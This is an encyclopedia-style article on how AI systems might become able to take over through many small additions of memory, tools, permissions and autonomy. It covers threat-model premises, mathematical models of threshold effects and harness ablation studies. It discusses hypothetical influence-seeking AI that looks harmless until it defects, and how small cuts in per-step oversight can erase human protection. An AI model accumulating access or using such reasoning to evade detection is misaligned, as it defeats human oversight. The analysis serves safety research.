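# Gradual accumulation of AI capabilities and access as a route to AI takeover

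## What is meant by a takeover through accumulation?

Takeover through accumulation is a proposed route by which artificial intelligence (AI) systems could become able to take control of humanity's future away from humans. In this scenario, developers and users add memory, search, tools, permissions and teams of AI agents one at a time, each for a good reason, until the combination makes a takeover possible. No single addition would be enough, and no dramatic advance is required. The idea is discussed in AI safety research, where it competes with an older picture in which one system suddenly leaps far ahead of all others. It remains a hypothesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts published in February 2026, described early signs of the relevant capabilities in existing systems, though not at levels that would let those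 systems escape human control.

### An assistant that grows by small steps

In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature for its assistant ChatGPT. The company gave everyday reasons for it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). A user who had mentioned owning a coffee shop would not have to repeat it, and a parent who had mentioned that their toddler likes jellyfish would get a jellyfish on the birthday card they were planning. In October 2024 OpenAI added web search, which gave users current news and sports scores with links to the sources (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024).

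A year later, in October 2025, ChatGPT gained the ability to search a firm's Slack messages, shared documents and code, for example to prepare a briefing before a client call (SiliconANGLE, *New ‘company knowledge’ feature enables ChatGPT to search files in external services*, 2025). It could see only what the employee using it was already allowed to see. At launch the feature did not work with web search, but OpenAI said in *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* that it planned to combine the two within months.

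The next addition was permission to act. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 22, 2026) introduced agents, AI systems that carry out work over many steps instead of answering one question. Each has files, code, tools and memory, can start on a schedule, and keeps working while its users are away. By default, it asks a person before it sends, edits or deletes anything in a connected app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says that for some apps, the agent's builder can change this setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask".

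Anthropic, a rival developer, has since made it normal for its AI to act without a person approving each step. The company explained in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent had been approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. From August 14, 2026, an automated check replaced these approvals by default in new sessions on most non-enterprise plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. When the company slipped a dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, they caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. This step made the product safer than it had been with inattentive human approval, so AI systems can keep gaining access without anyone being careless.

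### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. A *capability* is something a system can do when it has the means. For example, ChatGPT could write a persuasive email long before it could send one. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity available to the system for affecting the world, such as an email account, a budget or a machine to run code on. A *permission* is an authorization to use an affordance, with or without a human approving each use.

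A system may have an affordance without the matching permission, or the reverse. It may be able to reach and read a social media site but not have permission to post, or it may have permission to post but no connection to the site. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* makes the same distinction. Its settings range from asking every time, through allowing reading and low-risk actions without asking, to allowing all supported actions, but none of them connects an account. Below, *access* means affordances and permissions together.

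The *harness*, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the ChatGPT case, nearly everything added to the bare model is part of the harness, including *persistent memory* (information the system keeps between sessions) and *retrieval* (fetching relevant text or data from an outside store). An engineer at Rippling, one of the firms that tried OpenAI's agents early, said in the OpenAI announcement, "The hard part of building an agent is not the model." A customer's remark in a product launch should be treated with some caution, but it does show where much of the recent work has been done.

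*Takeover* means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. *Loss of control* is a broader term that includes every takeover, and writers use it loosely. Here it covers any case in which humans cannot constrain or stop an AI system, whether briefly or permanently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term both for humans passively ceding control and for AI systems actively undermining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

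The *threshold* is the combination of capability and access beyond which a takeover, if an AI system attempted one or stumbled into one, could succeed. More of one ingredient can make up for less of another. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) formalizes the threshold with three quantities that must reach critical levels in order: knowledge (K ≥ K\*), then control over the relevant machinery (C ≥ C\*), then competence (P ≥ P\*). The critical level of knowledge depends on the controls the system has to operate. It is low if pressing one button is enough and high if hundreds of operations must follow in exact sequence. Building a simpler interface, even for good reasons, therefore lowers K\* without changing the model. The paper also assumes that a level, once reached, stays reached long enough for the next steps. Revoking a permission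 would break this assumption.

### The argument in five premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs like this, with the question that would test each premise beside it.

1. Each addition is useful to the people who make it. What do memory, retrieval and tools each add when researchers measure them separately?
2. People judge each addition alone, against the situation just before it. Why do developers and users keep giving AI systems more access, and does anyone look at the total?
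3. Additions combine, so that the whole allows things the parts did not. How can small gains add up to a sharp change, and how do permissions combine?
4. Some combination of capability and access is enough for a takeover. Where would the threshold lie?
5. Nothing marks the moment when that combination arrives. What evidence would tell a slow build-up from a *jump* (one advance worth far more progress than the earlier trend predicts), and would a slow build-up leave time to stop it?

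If all five hold, AI systems could become able to take over while everyone involved makes defensible decisions and nobody notices the change.

Premise 4, read literally, is almost trivially true, since an AI system that was better than any human at strategy and engineering and controlled armies and power grids could surely take over. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the relevant skills as those that confer real power when used well, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. People disagree about whether ordinary additions of capability and access would lead to such a combination, and whether they would do so before someone stopped them.

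Premise 2 is too strong as a universal claim, because OpenAI does warn customers about some pairs of additions. For example, it cautions that if a builder connects an agent to a personal account and then puts the agent in a shared Slack channel, other people may be able to act through that account. But nobody seems to have the job of judging all the additions together. Stix and colleagues found that the capability thresholds in use do not usually account for compounding, such as one capability at a certain level combined with another at a certain level. Their own advice also mostly considers affordances one at a time, although they ask deployers to look for failures that cascade across connected systems and to repeat the review whenever the risk changes.

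Premise 5 has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no visible event marks the threshold. This is plausible, and Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say, especially in advance, when control is lost. The strong reading is that nobody could detect the approach to the threshold even by looking for it. This is a much bigger claim, and the first four premises don't support it.

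Being able to take over is also different from doing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines three conditions for loss of control: systems have the capabilities, they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Accumulation affects capabilities and opportunity. Why a system would use them against its makers is a separate question, so Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which everything needed is in place except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment (the system's goals differ from what humans intended) or a malfunction.

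### Two neighboring ideas

"Accumulative" and "gradual" also describe two other theories of how AI could end in catastrophe, and people mix them up with this one constantly.

One meaning of accumulation concerns damage to society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events, caused by superintelligent AI, that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, it comes from smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions are familiar ones, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Harm accumulates in this account, but the AI systems causing it might never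 become more capable or gain new permissions.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar process on a smaller scale. In its hypothetical example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is acceptable on its own, but together they may narrow the person's view. The example's logical structure matches premise 2 fairly well, but what accumulates is an effect on users, and no system comes closer to seizing anything.

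The other theory, set out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), concerns human influence. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, roughly 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose the influence that came with earning wages. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Losses in one system spread to the others because economic power brings political and cultural power, and people might end up unable to direct anything important, possibly amid great apparent prosperity. The theory does not depend on coordinated power-seeking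 by AI or a jump in capability.

Published work often groups these scenarios together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" in words close to Kasirzadeh's but illustrates it with a flowchart of AI displacing human workers, which is Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) classes both as incremental scenarios, in contrast to sudden takeover. That division does not cover the scenario in this section, where a slow build-up ends in a takeover that might be quick.

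The difference affects which remedies work. If an AI system accumulates access, withdrawing permissions helps, and a system with sound goals that never malfunctioned would be harmless even beyond the threshold. Neither remedy does much against gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. The two processes could still reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe competitive pressure under which firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that do not, and that pressure is also a reason to give an agent more permissions.

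### Where the argument comes from

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) objected to the common picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and overpowers the world. The first half of the post describes a slow decline in which institutions pursue whatever is easy to measure, and there may never be a clear point when people agree that things have gone wrong. This half is a precursor to the idea of gradual disempowerment more than to the accumulation argument.

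The second half of Christiano's account is closer to a takeover through accumulation. Training might produce systems that seek influence, and early on such systems would gain it by being useful and looking harmless, for example by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. As society automates more, it eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Christiano argued that influence-seeking systems then have a reason to stop cooperating. The result could be a rapid transition, perhaps set off by a war or a natural disaster. He added that a society that is good at correcting small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never mount a serious response. The account describes influence spread across a whole economy, and it depends on influence-seeking systems arising in the first place, which Christiano thought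 very plausible but did not demonstrate.

*Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, a 2023 forum post, described accumulation within software. It began with LangChain, a programming library for linking many calls to a language model into one process. Such chains had improved for reasons largely unrelated to how well the model completed text. The amount of text a model could take in at once had grown from about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) to 32,000, and one newer model cost a tenth as much per token as its predecessor. The post then described a hypothetical system built from separate components that predict how the world will change, score outcomes and plan actions. Each component might be well understood and fairly harmless alone. A programmer joins them with a simple search procedure and some "glue code", attaches tools, and has a system that outperforms the best-equipped humans at real tasks.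 Because the system is useful, its builder gives it more tools and computing power and lets it run longer. Eventually it does something dangerous, quite possibly because of an ordinary bug, without any deception or power-seeking.

The post described the practice of connecting models to more and more tools, which is now a product category. Its claim that harmless parts could combine into a superhuman system was presented as speculation, without measurements to support it.

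Stix and colleagues took up access in 2025 because researchers did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Without settling any of that, an organization can today list and restrict a system's affordances, its permissions and the setting in which it is deployed. They call these factors *extrinsic*, and call capability and propensity *intrinsic*. They expected economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions over time, even where people start out careful. They left to future research the central question of which combinations of capabilities, propensities and access carry a risk greater than the sum of the parts.

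## How can small gains add up to a sharp change?

Arithmetic can show how steady improvement in one quantity produces an abrupt change in another, although it cannot identify which combinations of capability and access are dangerous. The relevant models describe tasks with many steps, projects that need several things at once, contests against an opponent, and processes whose output feeds back into them. All of them rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Researchers have enough data to test the first model properly, and the data do not fully support it.

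### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^n. Testing a few single steps would rarely distinguish an agent with p = 0.99 from one with p = 0.999, but on a 100-step task the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90% of the time.

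The table shows what happens to a 100-step task if developers keep halving the error rate.

| Errors per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The first halving of the error rate removes more errors than all the later halvings combined, but a user would barely notice it. The next four halvings take the agent from hopeless to fairly dependable.

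A better harness can have the same effect without any change to the model. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If a checker catches every failed step and allows one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. A second retry raises the task's success rate to 90%. This calculation assumes a perfect checker, retries that are independent of earlier failures, and failed steps that do no lasting damage. An AI system trying to take control could not rely on the last assumption, because a clumsy attempt to steal a password may alert someone.

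Real tasks do not come in equal steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by time instead. In this model an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the time a skilled human would need for the task, S(t) is the agent's chance of success, and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success is the same whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

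Researchers can test the model against *time horizons*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent on a large set of software tasks, fits a curve of its success rate against the time human experts need, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. (The horizon measures the experts' time, and the AI itself is usually several times faster.) If Ord's model is right, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon should be about a seventh as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

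*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times. Ord thought the best AI model of the time was close enough to that prediction, given the noise. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It is a useful test case because its horizon is among the longest that METR's tasks can still measure. METR calls its own figures above 16 hours unreliable.

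| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life prediction from the 50% figure | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 0.32 |
| METR's published pair | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| METR's pair, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |

So the half-life model overstates the 80% horizon by a factor of more than three. The error is smaller for some other AI models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 5 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, a ratio of 0.26.

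Some of the discrepancy comes from the curve METR fits. It gives the horizon for any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% horizon. Counting all tasks under 15 minutes as successes cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved the agent's record, and nearly doubled its 80% horizon. Across recent models, other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both maximum changes to Opus 4.6 would bring the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon to about 0.30, close to Ord's prediction, though a single curve might not produce both. The test is still evidence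 against a constant failure rate, but weaker evidence than the published horizons suggest.

Gus Hamilton (2026) tried the Weibull, a more flexible curve from survival analysis, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before success drops off, and the shape κ sets whether the risk of failure changes during the task. A κ of 1 gives the half-life model, and a κ below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a κ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans were at about 0.37. On this evidence, Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 4, 2026). Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's does, but the two diverge widely at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, so these data don't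 establish how long a task current agents can complete 99% of the time.

The risk of failure may only appear to fall as an agent works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, with a constant failure rate within each task. Overall, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 7% of those still running fail in the ninth, because almost all of them are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot rule it out. Such curves are compatible even with a risk that rises during each task.

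Zhao also tested the assumption that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Squaring the 24-step success rate predicts that about 76% of the 48-step runs would be right to the end, but only 72% were still right halfway. The model did even worse in the second half, and success over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below what squaring the first-half success rates would give. This is an artificial task and a weak model by 2026 standards, but it shows that p can fall as n grows. When that happens, multiplying short-task success rates overestimates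 success on long tasks.

Under the half-life model, an agent's 50% horizon must double about four and a half times for its success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%. With a Weibull κ of 0.6, it takes seven and a half doublings, and with METR's published curve for Opus 4.6, it takes more than ten. On that evidence, success rises much more gradually than p^n would imply.

But these curves are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. The average success rate can therefore rise gradually even if AI goes quite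 suddenly from never succeeding to always succeeding on individual tasks. A takeover would be one particular undertaking, so we can infer little from the average about how abruptly it would become feasible.

### Requirements that must all be met

The accumulation argument depends more on multiplying the probabilities that a project's separate requirements are met. Suppose there are five independent requirements, each met with probability q. The probability that all five are met is q^5, which is 3% at q = 0.5, 59% at q = 0.9 and 95% at q = 0.99. The formula is the same as before with a smaller exponent, but here different people may meet the requirements. For example, one team improves the model's planning, another gives it memory, and a customer connects it to a payment system.

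The value of each part depends on the others. Suppose four of five required parts are each present with probability 0.5, and someone raises the probability of the fifth from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance of having all five rises from 0.6% to 5.6%. If the other four are each at 0.99, the same improvement raises it from 10% to 86%. The last missing part can therefore look like the cause of a dramatic change even if it is no more impressive than the earlier ones. An earlier test of that part, in a system that lacked the others, would have correctly found a small effect.

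Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, discuss how this could happen in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that the abilities that set humans apart may have come from many factors that each had to be good enough. AI might lag behind early humans in one of these factors, such as long-term memory, and become much more capable in practice once that factor is good enough. They say that they do not know which factors matter or how close AI is.

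The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the requirements are independent. Five requirements with a probability of 0.5 each might all depend on one thing, such as whether the system can write reliable code. They would then succeed or fail together, and the joint probability would be 50% instead of 3%. Meeting one requirement can also make another less likely, for example if memory makes an agent more capable but also leaves records that help people catch it. In the worst case, five requirements with a probability of 0.9 each would all be met only half the time.

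AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, argues in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that combining many narrow skills which mature at different times would probably not make general performance change much faster. Most of the skills would be in place long before the slowest one completed the set. The usual reply is that the dangerous skills (hacking, persuasion, AI research) all draw on general intelligence, so they should mature close together. If one lags, the others will have had more time to develop before it arrives. This reply has some force, but a long lag would make the change less surprising, because people would have time to study the skills AI already had and notice which one was missing.

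The model is less all-or-nothing when one part can substitute for another. An AI system that cannot obtain a bank account, for example, might persuade a person to pay on its behalf. If there are three independent ways to meet a requirement and each works half the time, at least one works 87.5% of the time. Five such requirements are all met 51% of the time, compared with 3% when each can be met in only one way. With many substitutes, no single addition is likely to be decisive, and the change is more gradual. But it also comes earlier, and withholding any one part does less to prevent it.

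### Contests

What counts in a contest is being better than the other side. Chess players measure this with the Elo rating system, in which a player's expected score depends only on the difference in ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a win. With equal ratings, the expected score is 50%. A player 400 points behind is expected to score about 9%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%. If a player starts far behind and gains points at a constant rate against an opponent whose rating stays the same, the expected score follows an S-curve. It barely rises at first, climbs quickly while the two ratings are close, and then levels off near 100%.

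People who expect dangerous AI abilities to appear suddenly often cite computer chess. In a popular version of the example, engines improved by 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. These numbers are inconsistent. An engine must gain about 763 points (2 × 400 × log10(9)) to raise its expected score from 10% to 90%, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, its expected score would be only about 66%. A reversal within ten years would require a gain of about 76 points a year.

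The correction doesn't alter the shape of the curve, but it makes the change take 50% longer. Progress in chess also looks less dramatic over a longer period. AI Impacts found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that machines were playing at the level of some humans by 1957 at the latest. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the top machine rating didn't pass the top human rating until 2006. So machines took about half a century to get from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest. Their progress was also steady. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, no advance between 1984 and 2018 equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and the notable exception was a jump equal to four years of progress in 2008. The world champion went from safe to beaten fairly quickly, but humans as a whole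 had decades of warning.

How quickly an AI system would overtake its human opponents also depends on how much extra hardware it needs to gain rating points. AI Impacts reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles, so gaining the 763 points would take roughly 13 to 25 doublings. It also estimates, very roughly, that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling in size, a rate at which two and a half doublings would be enough. If general AI improves at a rate closer to the estimate for brains, it could go from losing to winning quickly even though each doubling looks ordinary.

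Applying this to a takeover assumes that one number can rank both an AI system and human society, and that human society doesn't improve. But people would be using AI too. If the defenders gained 40 points a year while the attacker gained 50, the attacker would gain on them by only ten points a year, and its chance of winning would take 76 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI system would start with whatever access people had given it, against opponents who own the data centers. The same advantage in skill would therefore not give it the same chance of winning as in chess. Extra permissions could change that chance even if the system's skill stayed the same.

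### Feedback

Sometimes an improvement makes the next improvement easier. Suppose each unit of progress causes k further units, each of those causes k more, and so on. One initial unit then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), for k below 1.

The total is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the total by ten, twice the factor for the much larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

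Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to illustrate how small gains can produce a sharp change. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and runs away if it leads to more than one. Adding a little uranium can raise that average smoothly from just below one to just above it, with no change in the underlying physics. The corresponding loop in AI would be systems that build smarter systems, which build still smarter ones.

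Growth can still look gradual to people living through it when k crosses 1. After 100 rounds, a process with k = 0.99 has produced about 64 units and one with k = 1.01 about 173. After 1,000 rounds, the totals are 100 and about 2.1 million. A bomb completes its rounds in a tiny fraction of a second, but a round of AI research could take weeks or months if it includes training and testing a new model. During the early rounds, progress would look much the same whether k was slightly above or slightly below 1. Faster rounds would shorten that period, and AI researchers want AI to speed up research.

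The formula also treats k as fixed, but k could fall as easy discoveries run out or as faster researchers wait for computing power or experiments. Suppose k starts at 1.2, well into the runaway range, and falls by a tenth each round. The process dies out after producing about 8 units, less than a steady k of 0.9 would have given. Equally, k could rise if better tools make research easier. The nuclear comparison shows that such a threshold is possible, but it provides no estimate of k for AI research and no reason to think k would stay above one for long. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on the comparison, because they think AI would eventually surpass humans whether progress is fast or slow. They use thresholds to argue that people should act before the danger is obvious.

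### From the formulas to a takeover

The formulas refute, as a general rule, the common argument that because AI has improved gradually so far, any ability to take over would also appear gradually and give plenty of warning. They do not show that a takeover would be sudden, because that depends on how many steps it has, which parts have no substitute, how people respond, and whether progress speeds up further progress strongly enough.

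Compounding can also work against the AI system. If a takeover took 100 steps and people had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping each one, the system would complete all 100 only 0.6% of the time. If the chance were 0.1% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. Humans could thus lose most of their protection through a series of small reductions in oversight, much as small improvements could give an agent most of its reliability.

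A sharp change can still be predictable. Someone who knew that a task had 100 steps and had tracked the error rate per step as it fell from 8% to 2% could have forecast the rise in success. Forecasting a takeover this way would mean measuring the error rates, the missing parts and the strength of the feedback directly, instead of waiting for a visible change in what AI systems accomplish.

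## What do memory, retrieval and tools each add?

Researchers measure what one component contributes by running an *ablation*, in which they add or remove that component, keep the rest of the system the same, and compare scores. In ablations published in 2026, one component usually changed an agent's score by zero to ten points out of 100. A few raised it by around twenty, and some lowered it. The effect depended heavily on the model and the other components already in place. This is roughly what the third premise of the accumulation argument predicts, although none of the tests involved anything like a takeover.

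### How the parts work

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, handles everything else, including memory, retrieval and tool use. Ren, Chen and colleagues observe in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that changing the harness is usually faster and easier to reverse than changing the model.

The harness gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. The model can't run a tool itself, so it writes a request that names one and fills in the inputs. The harness checks the request, runs the tool, turns the output into text or an image, and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model then writes another request or, if it has what it needs, an answer.

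*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with nine tools for answering questions about images. To measure how far away the cabinets in a photo are, the model first calls a tool that finds objects, and gets back the photo with five cabinets outlined. The exact outlines are long lists of numbers, which would take up a lot of the model's *context* (the text it can take in at once) and give it very little information, so the harness stores them and shows the model only a name for them. The model then calls a tool that estimates distances, and asks for a short program that averages the distances inside each outline. The program uses the stored numbers, and the model reads the result.

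Web search is a form of retrieval. The harness fetches the text that best matches a query, by shared words or by a numerical measure of similar meaning, and adds it to the model's context. A longer context lets the model read more at once. According to *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), memory requires more than either, because something has to decide what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts between records and what to delete. For example, the agent in *HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps three sets of notes, which cover finished steps and verified facts, the current goal and next step, and which searches and tools have worked or failed. It rewrites all three when its context is nearly full, after three failures in a row, or after ten tool calls.

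On long tasks, an agent easily loses track of what it has already done if the record sits in the same growing text as every click, web page and error message. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) splits the work among three roles, normally all played by the same model. A manager keeps a list of requirements, results and facts and chooses the next subtask, but can't touch the computer. An executor carries out the subtask, with a fresh context each time. An auditor, which can inspect files and windows but not change them, checks what the executor did. The manager marks an item as complete only if the audit supports it, and the harness discards the executor's history. In one test, an agent without this arrangement noticed that a dialog box had stopped responding, but then went back to it for more than 400 steps.

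Simpler bookkeeping can prevent some of this. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), from Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a harness that counts failures itself and blocks any call that has already failed six times in the same way. It also counts unsaved edits in each window and reminds the model to save.

### Adding one mechanism at a time

In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues reported results on 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about images. They also built their harness in stages around two open models, Qwen3-VL-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured the score after each stage.

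| What the model has | 32B score | Gain | 8B score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 41.3 | | 37.1 | |
| + raw tools | 45.6 | +4.3 | 40.8 | +3.8 |
| + capability layer | 48.8 | +3.2 | 44.2 | +3.4 |
| + text-only memory | 49.1 | +0.3 | 44.9 | +0.7 |
| + memory that keeps images | 52.5 | +3.4 | 47.1 | +2.2 |

The capability layer gives the model full descriptions of the tools and turns their output into labeled images and short summaries. Text-only memory keeps data and web links for later steps but reduces images to descriptions. The last stage lets the model reuse the images themselves. The gains reported here are based on the scores in the paper's table. The paper's text lists gains of 4.5 and 3.1 points for the last stage, but those scores don't support these figures.

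On average, no stage adds as much as five points, and together they add about eleven for the larger model and ten for the smaller one. But the effects vary by type of question. Raw tools lowered the 8B model's score on general questions about images from 58.0 to 52.4, and only the complete harness brought it above where it had started, to 59.8. On search and research questions, raw tools added only 1.6 points to the 32B model's score, and the capability layer then added 7.9. The model could already search the web before that stage, but it did much better once it had proper descriptions of its tools and results in a form it could use.

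The ladder adds the mechanisms in one fixed order, so it doesn't show how much memory would have helped without the capability layer. Someone who had tested web search only at the second row would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

An unsuitable harness can also be worse than none. At a medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.8 with no tools, 43.8 in Codex (OpenAI's programming harness) and 56.5 in Zhou and colleagues' harness. Codex lowered Luna's average by more than seven points at the lowest reasoning setting and raised it by 0.6 at the highest. Two older visual harnesses lowered the averages of both Qwen models by 1.5 to 3.8 points. Researchers have more reason to tune their own harness than the ones they compare it with, so the gap between harnesses may be exaggerated.

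Luna gained more from the right tools than from reasoning for longer. It scored 49.9 with the new harness at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 44.3 without the tools at that setting and 48.0 without them at the highest.

### Keeping track of a long task

The biggest gains came from helping agents remember what they still had to do. Ma and colleagues' harness, which combines a manager, an executor and an auditor, raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. On WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix the command line with graphical interfaces, the rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. The harness used 24% fewer tokens than the baseline on Terminal-Bench but 2.3 times as many on WeaveBench. These figures are for all three parts together, so we can't tell from them which part matters most.

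The openJiuwen team tested the mechanisms in its harness by removing them one at a time. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the full harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks, while Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. Removing one mechanism lowered scores by between four and seven percentage points. But the team ran each of these tests only once, on tasks chosen because the mechanism should matter there, and in two cases the whole loss was two or three tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much scores varied when an unchanged system was run twice on 86 customer-service tasks. The average difference was zero, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to +7.3 points, so a four-point loss in a single run is weak evidence.

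Yu and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that tested two kinds of memory separately and together. Their agent handled returns and exchanges for a simulated online shop. One kind of memory was a library of written skills, such as how to exchange an item. The other was a record of the customer's open requests, and the harness closed a request only when the shop's software confirmed it.

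| Memory | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 58.1% | |
| Skills only | 60.1% | +2.0 |
| Record of open requests only | 82.0% | +23.9 |
| Both | 83.6% | +25.4 |

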